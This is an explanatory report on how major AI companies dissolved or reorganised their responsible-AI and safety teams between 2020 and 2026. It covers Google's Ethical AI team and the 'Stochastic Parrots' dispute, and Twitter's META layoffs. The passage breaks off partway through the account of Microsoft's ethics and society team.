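# How major AI companies dissolved and reorganised their safety and responsible-AI teams, 2020–2026

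## What these teams do and what it means to dissolve one

Large AI companies employ teams to find and limit the harms of the systems the rest of the company builds. One team may check a hiring tool for bias against women, while another tests whether a new model could help an attacker break into a power grid. Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Twitter, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each closed, cut, merged or moved at least one such team.

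Most of the teams were young when companies dissolved or reorganised them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do such work, and found that most technology companies took it up in earnest in 2018. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have direct knowledge of the industry. They found that the work had since become more professional, with dedicated job titles, routine tests and better records, but remained short of staff and support. More than 120 of the studies mention companies giving it lower priority than other AI development. Growth in a company's rules and tools is therefore poor evidence that the people who wrote them had secure jobs.

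### Four kinds of team

Some teams are research groups that publish. Members of Microsoft Research's *FATE* group (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) in New York draw on fields such as sociology and law to study how AI affects society. Such groups influence products mainly through advice. Microsoft describes one case involving Sarah Bird, who later led responsible-AI work for its Azure AI business. She was looking for customers for contextual bandits, a technique that learns what to show each user by trying out options on them. Potential customers proposed using it in job interviews and insurance claims. Bird wondered whether experimenting on people in those settings was ethical and asked FATE colleagues, which led to a joint research project. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the researchers could have blocked a sale.

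Other teams work alongside the designers and engineers of particular products. They run workshops, measure how a feature treats different groups of users, and write guidelines such as Google's People + AI Guidebook. Practitioners in one study reviewed by Deng and colleagues said the guidebook revealed risks to customers that they had missed. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on product teams' cooperation. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), which draws on interviews with 26 people at eight technology companies, describes a team that had product managers, engineers and designers but, as one interviewee put it, "we didn't have a product". Its members had to search the company for product teams willing to work with them.

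A company may also set up an office to write and apply internal rules. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI grew out of the Aether Committee, an internal advisory body on AI ethics. According to *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide*, on the website of Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, the office wrote the company's Responsible AI Standard with Aether's experts and took over the review of "sensitive uses". The standard requires product teams to fill in an impact assessment, report any sensitive use to the office, and recheck their systems against the definitions at least once a year.

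Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes one review. An employee submitted three proposed uses of facial recognition: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved through the building. An employee called a Responsible AI Champ then gathered the facts with the office and looked for guidance from similar cases. If there was none, or if the case needed more expertise, the Champ would take it to a working group of the Aether Committee. This kind of office is the easiest to examine from outside because its rules are written down, but the accounts of how it applies them come from Microsoft itself.

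The newest kind of team tests models for severe risks, though its results affect a release only if somebody has a duty to act on them. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team works on cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The name comes from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic reported that its models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology. It judged that they did not yet meet the thresholds at which it would see a substantially higher risk to national security.

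That duty is often missing. Most of the people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had little in the way of decision rights, the formal power to require changes to a product or model, delay it or stop it. They could measure a problem, but the product team decided whether to fix it. At a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist brought in before a major launch was told that there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Some interviewees did work under reviews that could require essential changes before release, and several thought product managers should have the last word.

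*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), based on 25 interviews, similarly found that staff relied on persuasion and personal contacts because they had no authority to order changes before a launch. Most interviewees in both studies worked on present harms, so the findings may not carry over to teams that test for severe risks. They still matter for judging a reorganisation, because it can't take away decision rights that a team never had.

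### Responsible AI and AI safety

Most companies have used "responsible AI" to mean work on the present harms of AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation, and on the company rules meant to limit them. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm from deliberate misuse and from systems that act against their developers' intentions. A large part of this work is alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took shape in the mid-2010s as AI systems came into practical use.

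Responsible AI and AI safety draw on research fields that share some concerns but rarely engage with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, the academic neighbour of responsible AI. (The paper itself uses "responsible AI" to cover both.) It found that ethics researchers study injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers try to anticipate risks from what AI systems are able to do. Both groups worry about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, yet 95.4 percent of the papers showed no real engagement with the other field. That figure should be treated with some caution, because a language model sorted the papers and the researchers checked only part of its work by hand. However, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found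 a similar divide using a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers. Specialists in the two fields are therefore not interchangeable. If a company closes a responsible-AI team and opens a safety team, the new team may have nobody who knows how to test a hiring tool for bias.

The cases from 2020 to 2023 mostly concern responsible AI, and those from 2024 onwards mostly concern AI safety, although Google continued to reorganise its responsibility teams after 2024. This is probably because companies built responsible-AI teams first. By 2022 and 2023 these teams had existed for several years, so companies looking for savings could cut them. Ahlawat and colleagues conducted interviews between February and July 2023 and report that several of their interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after the study.

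Testing for severe risks became a public commitment later. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) records that the company joined commitments announced at the White House in July 2023, which included internal and external security testing.

### The forms a change can take

Dissolution means the end of a team as a unit with its own name, leader and staff, whether or not anyone loses a job. Companies arrive there, or stop just short of it, in several ways:

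- The company lays off the whole team. This is the easiest change to date and the hardest to deny, though other staff may inherit some of the tasks.
- The company moves the team's people or tasks into other teams. This is absorption, and companies often call it integration.
- The team stays together under a new reporting line, the chain of managers above it. Those managers settle its budget and priorities, and they are the people to whom its members must appeal when a product team ignores them.
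- The leader leaves and a break-up follows. It is often unclear whether the leader left because of the coming break-up or whether the company broke up the team because it had nobody to run it.
- The company sets up a new team in place of the old one, with a different name and usually a different remit.

One case can combine several of these changes, and some may strengthen the work. When Microsoft moved functions from the Aether Committee to the Office of Responsible AI, reviews that a committee had run became the ongoing job of a permanent office.

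Even a well-meant reorganisation disrupts this work, because so much of it depends on knowing whom to ask. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff needed to get anything done. One of their interviewees, an intern, had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

Job losses are a bad guide to whether a team has been dissolved, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has a model review team of twelve people that tests every chatbot before release, reports to the company's chief lawyer, and must sign a form before any launch. The company moves five of them to product groups, four to research and three to the policy department, and the team's leader becomes an adviser to the chief executive. Nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut, but nobody is now responsible for the form, and each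 product group tests its own chatbot in its own way. A newspaper can accurately report that the company has disbanded the team, and a spokesperson can accurately reply that it has integrated its experts more closely with the products.

Now suppose that the company keeps the twelve people together, under the same name and leader, but changes two rules. The team will report to the head of products, and product groups must "consult" it instead of getting its signature. The team then finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice on doses of medicine. Previously, it would have delayed the launch by refusing to sign. Now it writes a memo, which the head of products, who has promised a launch date, reads before going ahead anyway. No newspaper reports the rule change because the team is still on the company's website, but the change has removed more protection than many real dissolutions did.

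Something close to the first half of the example happened at OpenAI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the seven employees to other teams and given their leader the title of chief futurist.

### Four questions for every case

Because a name or a headcount settles so little, each case needs answers to the same four questions.

1. What triggered the change? A general round of layoffs, a quarrel over a piece of research, a new chief executive and a wish to ship faster can all end in the same announcement, and they imply different things about the company.
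2. Where did the people go? Specialists who stay in the company can go on doing some of the work. Those who leave take with them their knowledge of its products.
3. Which tasks continued under a named owner? *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an interview study of practitioners, found that responsible-AI work "falls through the cracks" when roles are uncertain. Some practitioners in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) expected everyone in a company to share the responsibility one day, while many others wanted dedicated roles, and the choice between central teams and specialists inside product groups remains in dispute. On either view it should be possible to say who runs a given test.
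4. Who held decision rights afterwards? The answer includes the person who can overrule a warning, as well as the person who can give one. It also needs a comparison with the rules before the change, since some teams never had more than an advisory role.

### The limits of the evidence

Companies rarely publish their internal memos about breaking up a team. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks to journalists, statements by former employees, and replies from company spokespeople.

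Former employees can describe what they saw, but few of them were present when the decision was made. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He also said that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. His account is good evidence of how the company looked to a worried employee, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders intended.

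Company spokespeople are well informed about a reorganisation, but they choose their words carefully. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and pointed to research leaders for each area of risk who all reported to its head of safety. Both accounts describe separate leaders handling separate risks, but they differ on whether those people were still a team, which depends partly on how one defines "team".

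Academic studies help explain the general pattern but help very little with individual cases. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people who did talk may be unusually unhappy, or unusually secure in their jobs. To protect them, the researchers changed the names of people and companies, so nobody can match an interview to a known reorganisation. Numbers are also scarce. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) compares spending on safety staff with spending on more powerful systems, but had to rely on a rough estimate of how the companies were staffed.

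The trigger for a reorganisation is the hardest thing to establish because several possible causes usually occur together. A company may cut costs, rush out a product and lose a senior researcher in the same quarter, and timing alone cannot show which of these led to the change. Technology companies also reorganise constantly, which some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described as a habit of the industry, so a safety team may move for reasons unrelated to safety. To show that a company singled out a team, one would need to know how deeply it cut comparable teams at the same time, or to see a document in which a manager gives the reason.

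The other three questions are easier to answer from public evidence. Former staff list their new jobs in public, and companies publish policies and system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies also state when they would pause work on a model. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, for example, Microsoft says that it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. An outsider can check whether a company still publishes such a commitment after a reorganisation, but not whether anyone would act on it shortly before a launch.

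## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020–2023

Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Microsoft on an app that describes the world aloud to blind people, joined Google in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team, a small research group, in late 2017. Timnit Gebru became its co-leader in September 2018. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini had published *Gender Shades*, a study which found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was almost perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women.

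The team had about a dozen members and belonged to Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI lab. For *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, published in Wired, Simonite (2021) interviewed the team's leaders, Gebru and Mitchell, and several of their colleagues. He describes the team as more independent than Google's other responsible-AI groups, which had closer ties to the business. Gebru and Mitchell had persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists.

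### What the team produced

The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to improve Google's products, and she relied on persuasion to do it. Members noticed, for example, that Gmail's Smart Reply feature, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to assume engineers were men. One of them had a quiet chat with an engineer on the project, more conversations followed, and the product team stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

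The team's best-known practical invention is the model card, a short document that describes where an AI model works well and where it is likely to fail. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced it in January 2019. Suppose a company advertises software that finds 95 percent of the faces in photographs. Its model card might show that the software finds 99 percent of light-skinned faces in daylight and 80 percent of dark-skinned faces in poor light. A customer who wants to use the software at night would know not to rely on the advertised figure.

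The idea for model cards grew out of Gebru's earlier job designing audio circuits at Apple, where engineers consulted a data sheet for every component they considered using. She and other researchers had already proposed similar sheets for AI training data. Google's cloud division published model cards for products such as its face detector. The system cards that AI developers now issue with new models serve a similar purpose.

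Simonite also credits the team with helping to persuade Google to limit its sale of facial recognition. Microsoft and Amazon sold general-purpose services, while Google offered one that recognised only public figures, and only to media customers it had vetted. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, reviewers in its cloud division proposed in 2018 not to sell general-purpose facial recognition, and the Advanced Technology Review Council, a committee of senior product, research and business executives, agreed. The Ethical AI team could advise on such decisions, but the council had the authority to make them.

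### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict words. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Two of Google's other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody invited the Ethical AI team. That month Gebru contacted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they decided to write a paper on the risks of such models. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of her team.

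The paper reviews earlier studies and reports no new experiments. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, make four main arguments in the published version:

- Large models are costly to the environment. An earlier study had estimated that one elaborate training procedure, which included an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Training a basic version of BERT once took far less, roughly the energy of a flight across America. The people most exposed to climate change often speak languages for which nobody builds such models.
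- A very large collection of text can still be unrepresentative. Developers of OpenAI's GPT-2 gathered web pages to which Reddit users had linked, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of American Reddit users were men. Filters can make this worse. One widely used collection leaves out any page with a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, which also removes pages by and for gay and transgender people.
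- Researchers may be putting their effort in the wrong place. Language models learn patterns in the form of language without access to its meaning, so high scores on tests of "understanding" can mislead.
- People read meaning into fluent text whether or not there is any. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning", as "attack them".

The title comes from the last two arguments. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that combines words according to how often they occur together in its training data, without reference to their meaning.

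Bender and colleagues recommend that developers weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, and collect only as much data as they can document. The second recommendation was already part of the paper's argument before Google objected to the paper. VentureBeat (2020) quoted a draft passage on datasets too large to document, and the published version contains almost the same sentence.

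Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw it after submission told Simonite it was "middle of the road". But it questioned a technology that Google was building into its main product, and mentioned BERT more than a dozen times.

### The demand to withdraw it

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and got approval the next day, according to Vice. She had told Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI research, about the draft. He replied that the subject was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it. In an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment. She had also warned public relations and policy staff about it before writing began.

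The dispute then took less than a month:

- In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia managed Samy Bengio, who managed Gebru and Mitchell. She told Gebru either to withdraw the paper or to remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November, and said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable.
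- On 26 November, which was Thanksgiving, Bengio read Gebru a document listing the paper's faults. Kacholia had told him not to send it to her. By Gebru's account it suggested no specific edits. It complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and it claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described.
- On 27 November Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply, in which she asked how she could revise the paper.
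- On 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it.
- On 1 December Gebru offered Kacholia a deal. She would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave the company, once she had had time to make sure that her team could cope.
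- The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain. She accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.
- On 2 December Kacholia rejected the deal by email and ended Gebru's employment.

### Whether she resigned or Google fired her

Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Dean told staff the next day that she had made demands and had written that she would leave and "work on an end date" if Google did not meet them. He said Google had accepted her decision to resign. Gebru replied that she had asked to negotiate, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). In June 2021, Google still maintained that she had resigned.

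The two sides agree on most of the events. Gebru had written that she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them. Kacholia's email also told her, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", and gave as a further reason that parts of her message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". "Fired" is the better description because Google chose the date and cited her conduct. The company's version has some basis, since she had offered in writing to leave.

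### Dean's objections to the paper

Dean raised three objections in his email. The first was that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks for review, and that somebody had then approved it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. His account fits the dates that Vice reported. Whether this was a serious breach depends on how strictly Google applied the rule to other papers. Google Walkout for Real Change, an employee group that had organised protests in 2018 over sexual harassment, used data on internal reviews to dispute Dean's account.

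Dean's other two objections were about content. He wrote that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later research that had made them much more efficient, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. The published version describes techniques for shrinking models, although Bender and colleagues add that the smaller models still need a great deal of data and computing. On bias, they argue that automated tests for offensive language are unreliable, partly because some tests rate text as more offensive just for mentioning certain groups. They may have added some of this after November, so the published paper is not enough to judge how fair Dean's criticism of the earlier draft was.

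Even if Dean was right on both points, his objections could justify a request for changes, but they do not explain why Google told the authors to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Missing references are easy to add. Simonite notes that such complaints normally lead to revision, and Gebru had asked what to change. The conference's reviewers, who had no stake in Google's products, accepted the paper.

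It is still unclear why Google went so far. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia made the final decision, but neither has said publicly who first complained about the paper. Simonite reports several explanations from people at Google. One employee with experience of research review said that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, the company's oldest and most powerful businesses. Others suspected rival responsible-AI groups, which had better relations with product teams and may have thought that Gebru was intruding on their work.

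Gebru had also been in a longer conflict with her managers. She and Mitchell had complained since 2018 about the treatment of women at Google, and in 2019 they helped circulate a document about it. Gebru and another woman had once warned Dean about a man, who then accused them of defamation, and the two women hired their own lawyers. One Google researcher called her behaviour "very far outside the norm", while others valued her frankness. Google told Simonite that managers withheld details of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company.

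In June 2020, before this dispute, Google introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics such as race, gender and political ideology, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Verge's *Google reportedly asked employees to ‘strike a positive tone’ in research paper* (2020). Reuters also reported that a senior manager had told the researchers behind one paper to "strike a positive tone". The report makes it less likely that the dispute was only a personal quarrel, but it does not show that the new review stopped Gebru's paper.

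### The reorganisation and Mitchell's dismissal

Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter criticising the company, and some prominent academics refused to review Google's papers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff he was investigating. In mid-December the remaining members of the Ethical AI team sent him demands that included an apology and Gebru's reinstatement. They also wanted Kacholia removed from their reporting line. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020).

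On 18 February 2021, Google announced that it was moving its responsible-AI research teams, including Ethical AI, into a new centre under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president who had until then worked on keeping Google's services reliable. In the company's announcement, *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), Croak described a field full of conflict over basic definitions and said she wanted people to discuss them "in a more diplomatic way". As a member of the Advanced Technology Review Council, she had earlier told Gebru that the disputed paper sounded interesting and asked for a copy, which Gebru never had the chance to send.

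The reorganisation met one of the team's demands. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reported that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. But Croak reported to Dean, who had made the decision about the paper with Kacholia, so an appeal against Croak would still go to him. Google also made the change without involving the people it affected. Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* quotes a member of the Ethical AI team as saying they were "the last to know about a massive reorganisation".

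After Gebru's exit, Mitchell wrote a program to search her company email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory, according to Simonite's sources at Google. Google suspended her in January, saying she had triggered a security system, and dismissed her on 19 February, a day after it announced Croak's appointment. The company said it had found "multiple violations of our code of conduct", as well as of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

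Mitchell may have broken the security rules, and Google may also have been readier to punish her because of her complaints. To judge either claim, an outsider would need to know which documents she copied and how Google treated other employees who did the same. Google has not published that information.

By June 2021, Bengio had also resigned to join Apple, after 14 years of working on AI at Google. Both Gebru and Mitchell considered him an ally. David Baker, a director who had been at the company for 16 years, quit publicly over its treatment of Gebru. Alex Hanna, a sociologist on the team, stayed for another year. In her letter, *On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint*, Hanna (2022) called the team one of the most inclusive she had known and said she appreciated her colleagues in spite of Google's culture. The Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group, printed it with another departing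 employee's letter.

Google absorbed the Ethical AI team into a larger organisation, where the remaining members continued to work, and never formally abolished it. But in just over a year the team of about a dozen lost both of its leaders, their manager and at least one other researcher. Google described the team to Simonite as a tiny and relatively unimportant part of its work on responsible AI. That was true of its headcount but less true of its role, since the other groups were more closely tied to the products they studied.

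### What became of Google's promises

Dean told staff in February 2021 that Google had finished its investigation of Gebru's departure. He said he was sorry that the company had not handled her exit "with more sensitivity", and announced several changes.

One change concerned the review of research. Dean promised firmer guidance on the company's goals and priorities, and a Google source later told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other experts in the company. Google reported at the end of 2021 that it had updated the process "to increase consistency and transparency". That is evidence that the procedure changed, but it does not show whether authors can now appeal against a rejection or learn who objected to their work, as Gebru had asked to do. Adding reviewers from product teams may make decisions more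 consistent, but it also gives those teams more chances to object to criticism of their own products.

Researchers had reason to worry about such input. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email about company lawyers' changes to a different paper on language models, which came out after Gebru left. He wrote that the lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology, which he compared to "Big Brother stepping in". His complaint predates the new guidance, so it is not evidence of how the revised process worked.

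Google also promised to change how it managed staff. Dean said progress on diversity would count in senior executives' performance reviews. According to the 2021 report, the company appointed HR specialists to review certain sensitive departures and more than doubled its employee retention team. These measures responded to the way Gebru's job ended, but did not change who could block a paper.

The promise to employ more people on responsible AI is the hardest to check. Google said in 2021 that it already had hundreds of people in this work and would expand the teams. By the end of the year it described Croak's organisation as "growing to 200 experts". In March 2022, *Lift as you lead* (Jana, 2022), an article on Google's blog, gave a figure of more than 200 people, but that included a separate governance team, Responsible Innovation, under Jen Gennai. The figure therefore does not show that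 Croak's organisation alone had reached 200.

The figure of 200 is also a poor measure of growth because Google wrote that it had formed Croak's organisation by combining "dozens of research and technical teams", so the new unit could be large without any new hiring. Reports at the time of Croak's appointment gave a smaller number of teams. DQINDIA's *Meet Google’s new lead for ethical AI research after Timnit Gebru’s departure* put it at 10. Google may have added more during the year or counted them differently. Testing the promise would require the number of people doing this work across all of those teams before and after the merger, which neither of Google's two statements gives. Google also counted "experts" and "people", who may include engineers and designers as well as researchers who study ethics.

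### Who could stop a language model

In 2021, the year after the dispute, the Advanced Technology Review Council decided that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should launch no such model without a full review under the AI Principles it had published in 2018. The decision formally restricted the technology that Bender and colleagues had criticised. Google did not credit them in its report, and the council may have acted for other reasons, since companies across the industry were then competing to build larger models. In May 2021 Google announced that language models would play a more central role in its search engine and voice assistant.

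Google's review bodies sometimes turned down business. In 2019, a committee in the cloud division decided not to build a product for assessing creditworthiness because it might discriminate by race or gender. Four senior executives on another committee, who had to agree unanimously, later rejected many proposals for custom systems of this kind, and the division then paused all such work. These examples come from Google's own report, and the company had reason to choose cases that reflected well on it. Still, they show that some people at Google had the power to stop a product both before and after the reorganisation. The Ethical AI team never had that power, and in 2021 its members lost much of their independence as researchers, as well as the two leaders who had argued their case to executives.

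### Where the people and the work went

The paper came out in March 2021 at a leading conference on fairness in computing, whose organisers dropped Google as a sponsor. It lists Gebru's affiliation as Black in AI, a network of researchers she had co-founded. A fourth author is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. The acknowledgements state that seven people did the work but "some were required by their employer to remove their names". They also thank Bengio, who had been made to read out Google's objections.

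Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper brought the work far more attention than Bender and her co-authors had expected. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, held an event on it with Bender as the main speaker. The dispute also affected how outsiders saw research inside companies. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down $60,000 from Google in protest. In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai with questions about the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI.

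Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation modelled partly on her old team. Hanna joined as director of research in February 2022. AIWI, which documents cases of whistleblowing in AI, puts DAIR's funding at more than $3.7 million. DAIR's researchers can publish without a technology company's permission, but they cannot walk over to a product engineer's desk, as a member of the Ethical AI team did over Smart Reply. Few independent groups can afford the computing power available inside Google.

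Mitchell joined Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download, and became its chief ethics scientist. Model cards, which her team at Google invented, are a standard part of the site and so reached many developers outside Google.

The people who stayed at Google kept publishing. In 2021 the company released tools for finding biases in datasets and a guide to writing "data cards", which apply the idea behind model cards to training data. Its researchers published work on the environmental impact of large models, one of the subjects over which Google had challenged Gebru's paper. In *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, Croak (2023) reviewed a year of technical and social research on responsible AI. Google Research's *Responsible AI* lists further posts into early 2024, on subjects such as protecting the privacy of people whose data helps train a model. Later that year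 Google began moving its responsibility staff again.

The volume of this work shows that Google continued its research on responsible AI after 2021. It is less clear whether the company still tolerated the kind of criticism the Ethical AI team had been known for. Much of the later work Google highlighted offers tools and methods for building AI systems better, whereas Gebru's team had also asked whether the company should build some of them at all. The publication record is not enough to judge this, because it leaves out papers that reviewers stopped and papers that researchers decided were not worth the trouble of writing.

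## Layoffs at Twitter and Microsoft, 2022–2023

Google kept most of its Ethical AI researchers and gave them new managers, but Twitter and Microsoft laid off their teams. Twitter did so in a single round of mass layoffs under a new owner. Microsoft did so in two steps over about five months, and a vice president was recorded explaining the first step to the staff.

### Twitter's META team

Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team was known as META, though it had no connection with Facebook's owner. Led by engineering director Rumman Chowdhury, it studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated people fairly and published faults it found in the company's products.

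The best-known example began in autumn 2020, when users complained that Twitter's cropped previews of large photographs often seemed to keep a white face and cut out a Black one. The software scored every part of a picture by how likely people were to look at it, then centred the preview on the highest-scoring point.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), a paper by company researchers that Chowdhury reviewed before publication, describes how they tested the software. They took photographs of celebrities whose race and gender a public database recorded, and joined them in pairs, with one person from each of two groups. They then noted which person the highest-scoring point fell on. Software that treated the groups equally would choose each of them half the time. Twitter reported these departures from equal treatment:

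- 8 percent in favour of women over men
- 4 percent in favour of white people over Black people
- 7 percent in favour of white women over Black women
- 2 percent in favour of white men over Black men

Users had also suspected that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. The researchers found that in about three of every 100 images in each group, the software focused on something other than the head, typically an object such as the number on a sports shirt.

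Part of the problem was that the software used only the highest score, so a face scoring 0.80 would be cropped out of the preview in favour of one scoring 0.81. The researchers also argued that equal rates would not be enough, because people should be able to decide how they appear in their own pictures. They recommended that Twitter stop cropping in this way. In spring 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photographs in full on its phone apps. The complaints had already embarrassed the company, so the audit may not have been the deciding factor.

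The team later ran a "bias bounty", a contest in which outsiders looked for further faults in the cropping software. In October 2021 the team published evidence that Twitter's algorithms promoted right-leaning news sources more than left-leaning ones.

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. According to ForkLog, Chowdhury said about a week before the layoffs that the group had paused its work because of the takeover. "We were told clearly not to rock the boat," she said. On 4 November Twitter laid off about half its staff. VentureBeat reported that the whole META team lost their jobs, and Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members who said they had been laid off.

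Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager on the team, listed its research on algorithmic amplification, its work to give users more choice over algorithms, and its development of tools for ethical AI, and wrote, "All that is gone." Other researchers could still read the published papers, but they could not repeat or extend most of the work without Twitter's internal data. According to ForkLog, Chowdhury also said that the team had done new research on political bias that could have helped social networks avoid punishing some viewpoints unfairly.

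It is unclear whether Musk's managers singled the team out. Companies were closing research teams of many kinds that month. VentureBeat noted that Meta's layoffs a week later included a 50-person group working on subjects such as ranking and chip design. Chowdhury, by then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), said the team had worried about the change of leadership because people mistook its scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". A random cut of half the staff would probably have spared some of the team, so somebody likely decided to close it. That person may have shared the prejudice Chowdhury described, or may have thought Twitter could run without an ethics team.

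### How Microsoft's ethics and society team worked

Microsoft's ethics and society team was part of the company's AI organisation and was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. Most of what is known about its work and dissolution comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which draws on accounts from current and former employees and a recording of a meeting.

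The team's main task was turning the company's AI principles into decisions about products. Microsoft had six principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and its Office of Responsible AI wrote rules based on them. A former employee told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how the principles applied and created rules where none existed.

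One of its tools was a role-playing game called Judgment Call. Each player draws cards that specify a person affected by a product, one of Microsoft's principles and a star rating, then writes the review this person might leave. The group discusses the reviews and considers what to change.

Suppose the product is a camera that unlocks an office door when it recognises an employee's face. One designer draws a night cleaner, fairness and two stars. She writes that the camera often fails to recognise the cleaner in the dim corridor, and that the cleaner's employer docks her pay for arriving late. The engineers had tested the camera only in daylight and had never considered what happens to someone who is locked out. They now know to test it in poor light and provide another way to open the door. The word "fairness" in a list of principles would probably not have led them to do either.

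The game cannot show how often a problem will occur, and it depends on the players' imagination. It works only if designers agree to play it and managers agree to act on the problems players identify. The team published the game as part of a larger toolkit, so other companies could use it.

### The warning about Bing Image Creator

In 2022 the team turned to the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products. One such product was Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Team members tested it and wrote in a memo that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works".

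The team warned in the memo that people could copy an artist's style so easily that the artist might lose income. It added that few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data, and that many did not know what the technology could do with it. OpenAI had also changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they made, which the team called "ethically suspect" if an image closely reproduced somebody else's work.

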